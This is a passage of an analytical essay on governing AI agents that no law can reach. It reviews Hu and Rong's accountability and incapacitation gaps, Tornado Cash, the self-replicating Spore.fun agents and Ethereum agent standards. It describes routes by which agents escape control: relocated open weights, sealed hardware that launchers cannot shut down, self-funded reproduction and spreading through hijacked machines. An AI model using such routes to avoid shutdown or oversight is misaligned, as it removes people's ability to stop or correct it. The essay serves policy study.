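| Identity | A verified customer | An agent that no one can trace to a person | Someone to address |
| Ownership | One person or company in charge | No one with an override | Someone who can stop the system |

A system can escape control without being extreme on every dimension. An agent on an ordinary cloud server is easy to stop, but if its weights are public and its harness is open-source, its operator can move it to a less visible machine as soon as the cloud company asks questions.

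Hu and Rong call the lack of anyone responsible an accountability gap, and a responsible person's inability to stop the system an incapacitation gap.

Tornado Cash, their main example of the incapacitation gap, mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't match deposits with withdrawals. The program runs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers). Nobody can alter the program, so it kept running after a court jailed its co-founder Alexey Pertsev for money laundering in 2024.

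Hu and Rong correctly conclude that punishment had no effect on Tornado Cash's running code. But according to their own sources, sanctions sharply reduced the volume of transactions, because people still had to reach Tornado Cash through identifiable companies, many of which complied and stopped helping. An AI agent that needs a bank or a cloud provider is vulnerable in the same way.

Hu and Rong's example of both gaps at once is Spore.fun, where agents fund themselves and their offspring with their own cryptocurrency tokens. The agents run on open-source software inside sealed hardware. The offspring vary at random in how often they post, how their prompts are worded and when they trade. Hu and Rong report that there have been five generations and that the people who launched the system can't inspect the agents, seize their money or shut them down.

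This account draws on Hu and Rong's own earlier study of Spore.fun. The agents look less independent than it implies, because they can reproduce only if people buy their tokens. An exchange that refused to list the tokens would slow them down. The owner of a sealed machine can also unplug it, and the agent then survives only if a copy exists elsewhere and another owner will take its money.

### Writing rules into protocols

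Hu and Rong argue that if nobody can receive an order, the rules should be part of the technical systems that agents have to use. They compare this to a barrier down the middle of a road, which stops even drivers who have never read the traffic laws. Following the philosopher John Searle, they separate rules that regulate an existing activity from rules that define what counts as a valid action. A speed limit is the first kind. The rules of chess are the second kind, so moving a rook diagonally is invalid rather than punishable.

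Two draft standards for Ethereum show how this might work for agents. ERC-8004 sets up public registries of agents' identities, reputations and checked work. Only registered agents can be found or build a reputation through them. ERC-8183 governs payment. If one agent hires another to translate a contract, the first locks the fee in a program on the blockchain, the second delivers the translation, and the program releases the money only after an evaluator confirms the work. An optional check can prevent the fee from being locked if the translator's reputation is too low. No one needs to know which human, if any, is behind either agent.

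These registries leave openings for fraud. The evaluator could be another agent run by the translator's owner. An agent with a ruined reputation could register again under a new name. Making registration expensive would deter this, but it would also keep out honest beginners. Hu and Rong present the drafts as early experiments and acknowledge that the drafts govern only agents that choose to use them.

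Agents that sell services to strangers have a reason to use them, because a good reputation brings in customers, but an agent that spreads through hijacked machines sells nothing and needs no reputation. The open markets for computing power could do more by requiring registration before they rent out a machine, but they attract customers partly by not requiring it. If one market started to require it, some customers would leave for another. Hu and Rong call this enforcement migration and note that Bitcoin miners moved abroad when China banned mining in 2021.

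Governments could require the companies that make sealed hardware, or the developers who maintain popular blockchain software, to build the rules in. Hu and Rong expect policy to move in this direction, since these groups are few and easy to identify while the agents' operators are not. This is the most convincing part of their argument. The protocols would then depend on ordinary law applied to known companies, much as chip and cloud controls do.

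Hu and Rong set their four conditions because whoever writes such rules decides what thousands of strangers can do with their own software. Legitimacy means that an accepted public process has authorised the rules. Votes among token-holders are a poor substitute because turnout is low and the rich have more votes. Contestability means that people can challenge and revise the rules, such as through upgrades or clauses that make a rule expire. Transparency requires a readable explanation of the values and trade-offs in the code, in addition to the code itself. Non-domination means that no designer, wealthy token-holder or machine owner can use the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over others.

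Contestability is the hardest of these to satisfy. A government or a rich investor may take over any power to amend the protocol, but if nobody can amend it, a mistake in the rules will be as hard to stop as Tornado Cash. A delay between announcing a change and applying it would give users time to object or leave, although it would also delay an urgent fix.

### How many operators are beyond reach

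Nobody has counted the operators that no law can reach, but the evidence on who runs open-weight models suggests that the two gaps are very unevenly spread.

| Who | Can the authorities identify someone? | Can that person stop the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, running Qwen on American servers | Yes | Yes |
| A firm that left its Ollama server open | Usually, through its internet address | Yes, on its own machine |
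| A criminal running a modified model at home | Only after an investigation, perhaps abroad | Yes, unless copies have spread |
| The developer of an open-weight model | Yes | No, for copies already out |
| The people who launched Spore.fun | Possibly | No, according to Hu and Rong |

AI systems with nobody to hold accountable seem rare. The companies that handle most commercial traffic have names, customers and bank accounts, and Airbnb and DoorDash answered Congress's questions in writing. The tens of thousands of exposed Ollama servers have internet addresses, which a hosting company or internet provider can usually match to a customer. Criminals are harder to find, but the obstacles are practical ones, police time and foreign cooperation. Spore.fun is the only working system that Hu and Rong describe in any detail as having nobody in control.

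The incapacitation gap is more common, because every developer that publishes weights creates one, even without a blockchain or sealed hardware. An order to the developer therefore has to come before release, and any later order has to go to operators.

Regulators can do that most easily where operators are large. If a rule reached a model's 100 biggest operators and they handled 90% of its use, it would cover most of the harm that grows with use, such as bad advice or leaked customer data. It would be much less effective against an agent that copies itself, since one of the small operators outside the rule could start the copying.
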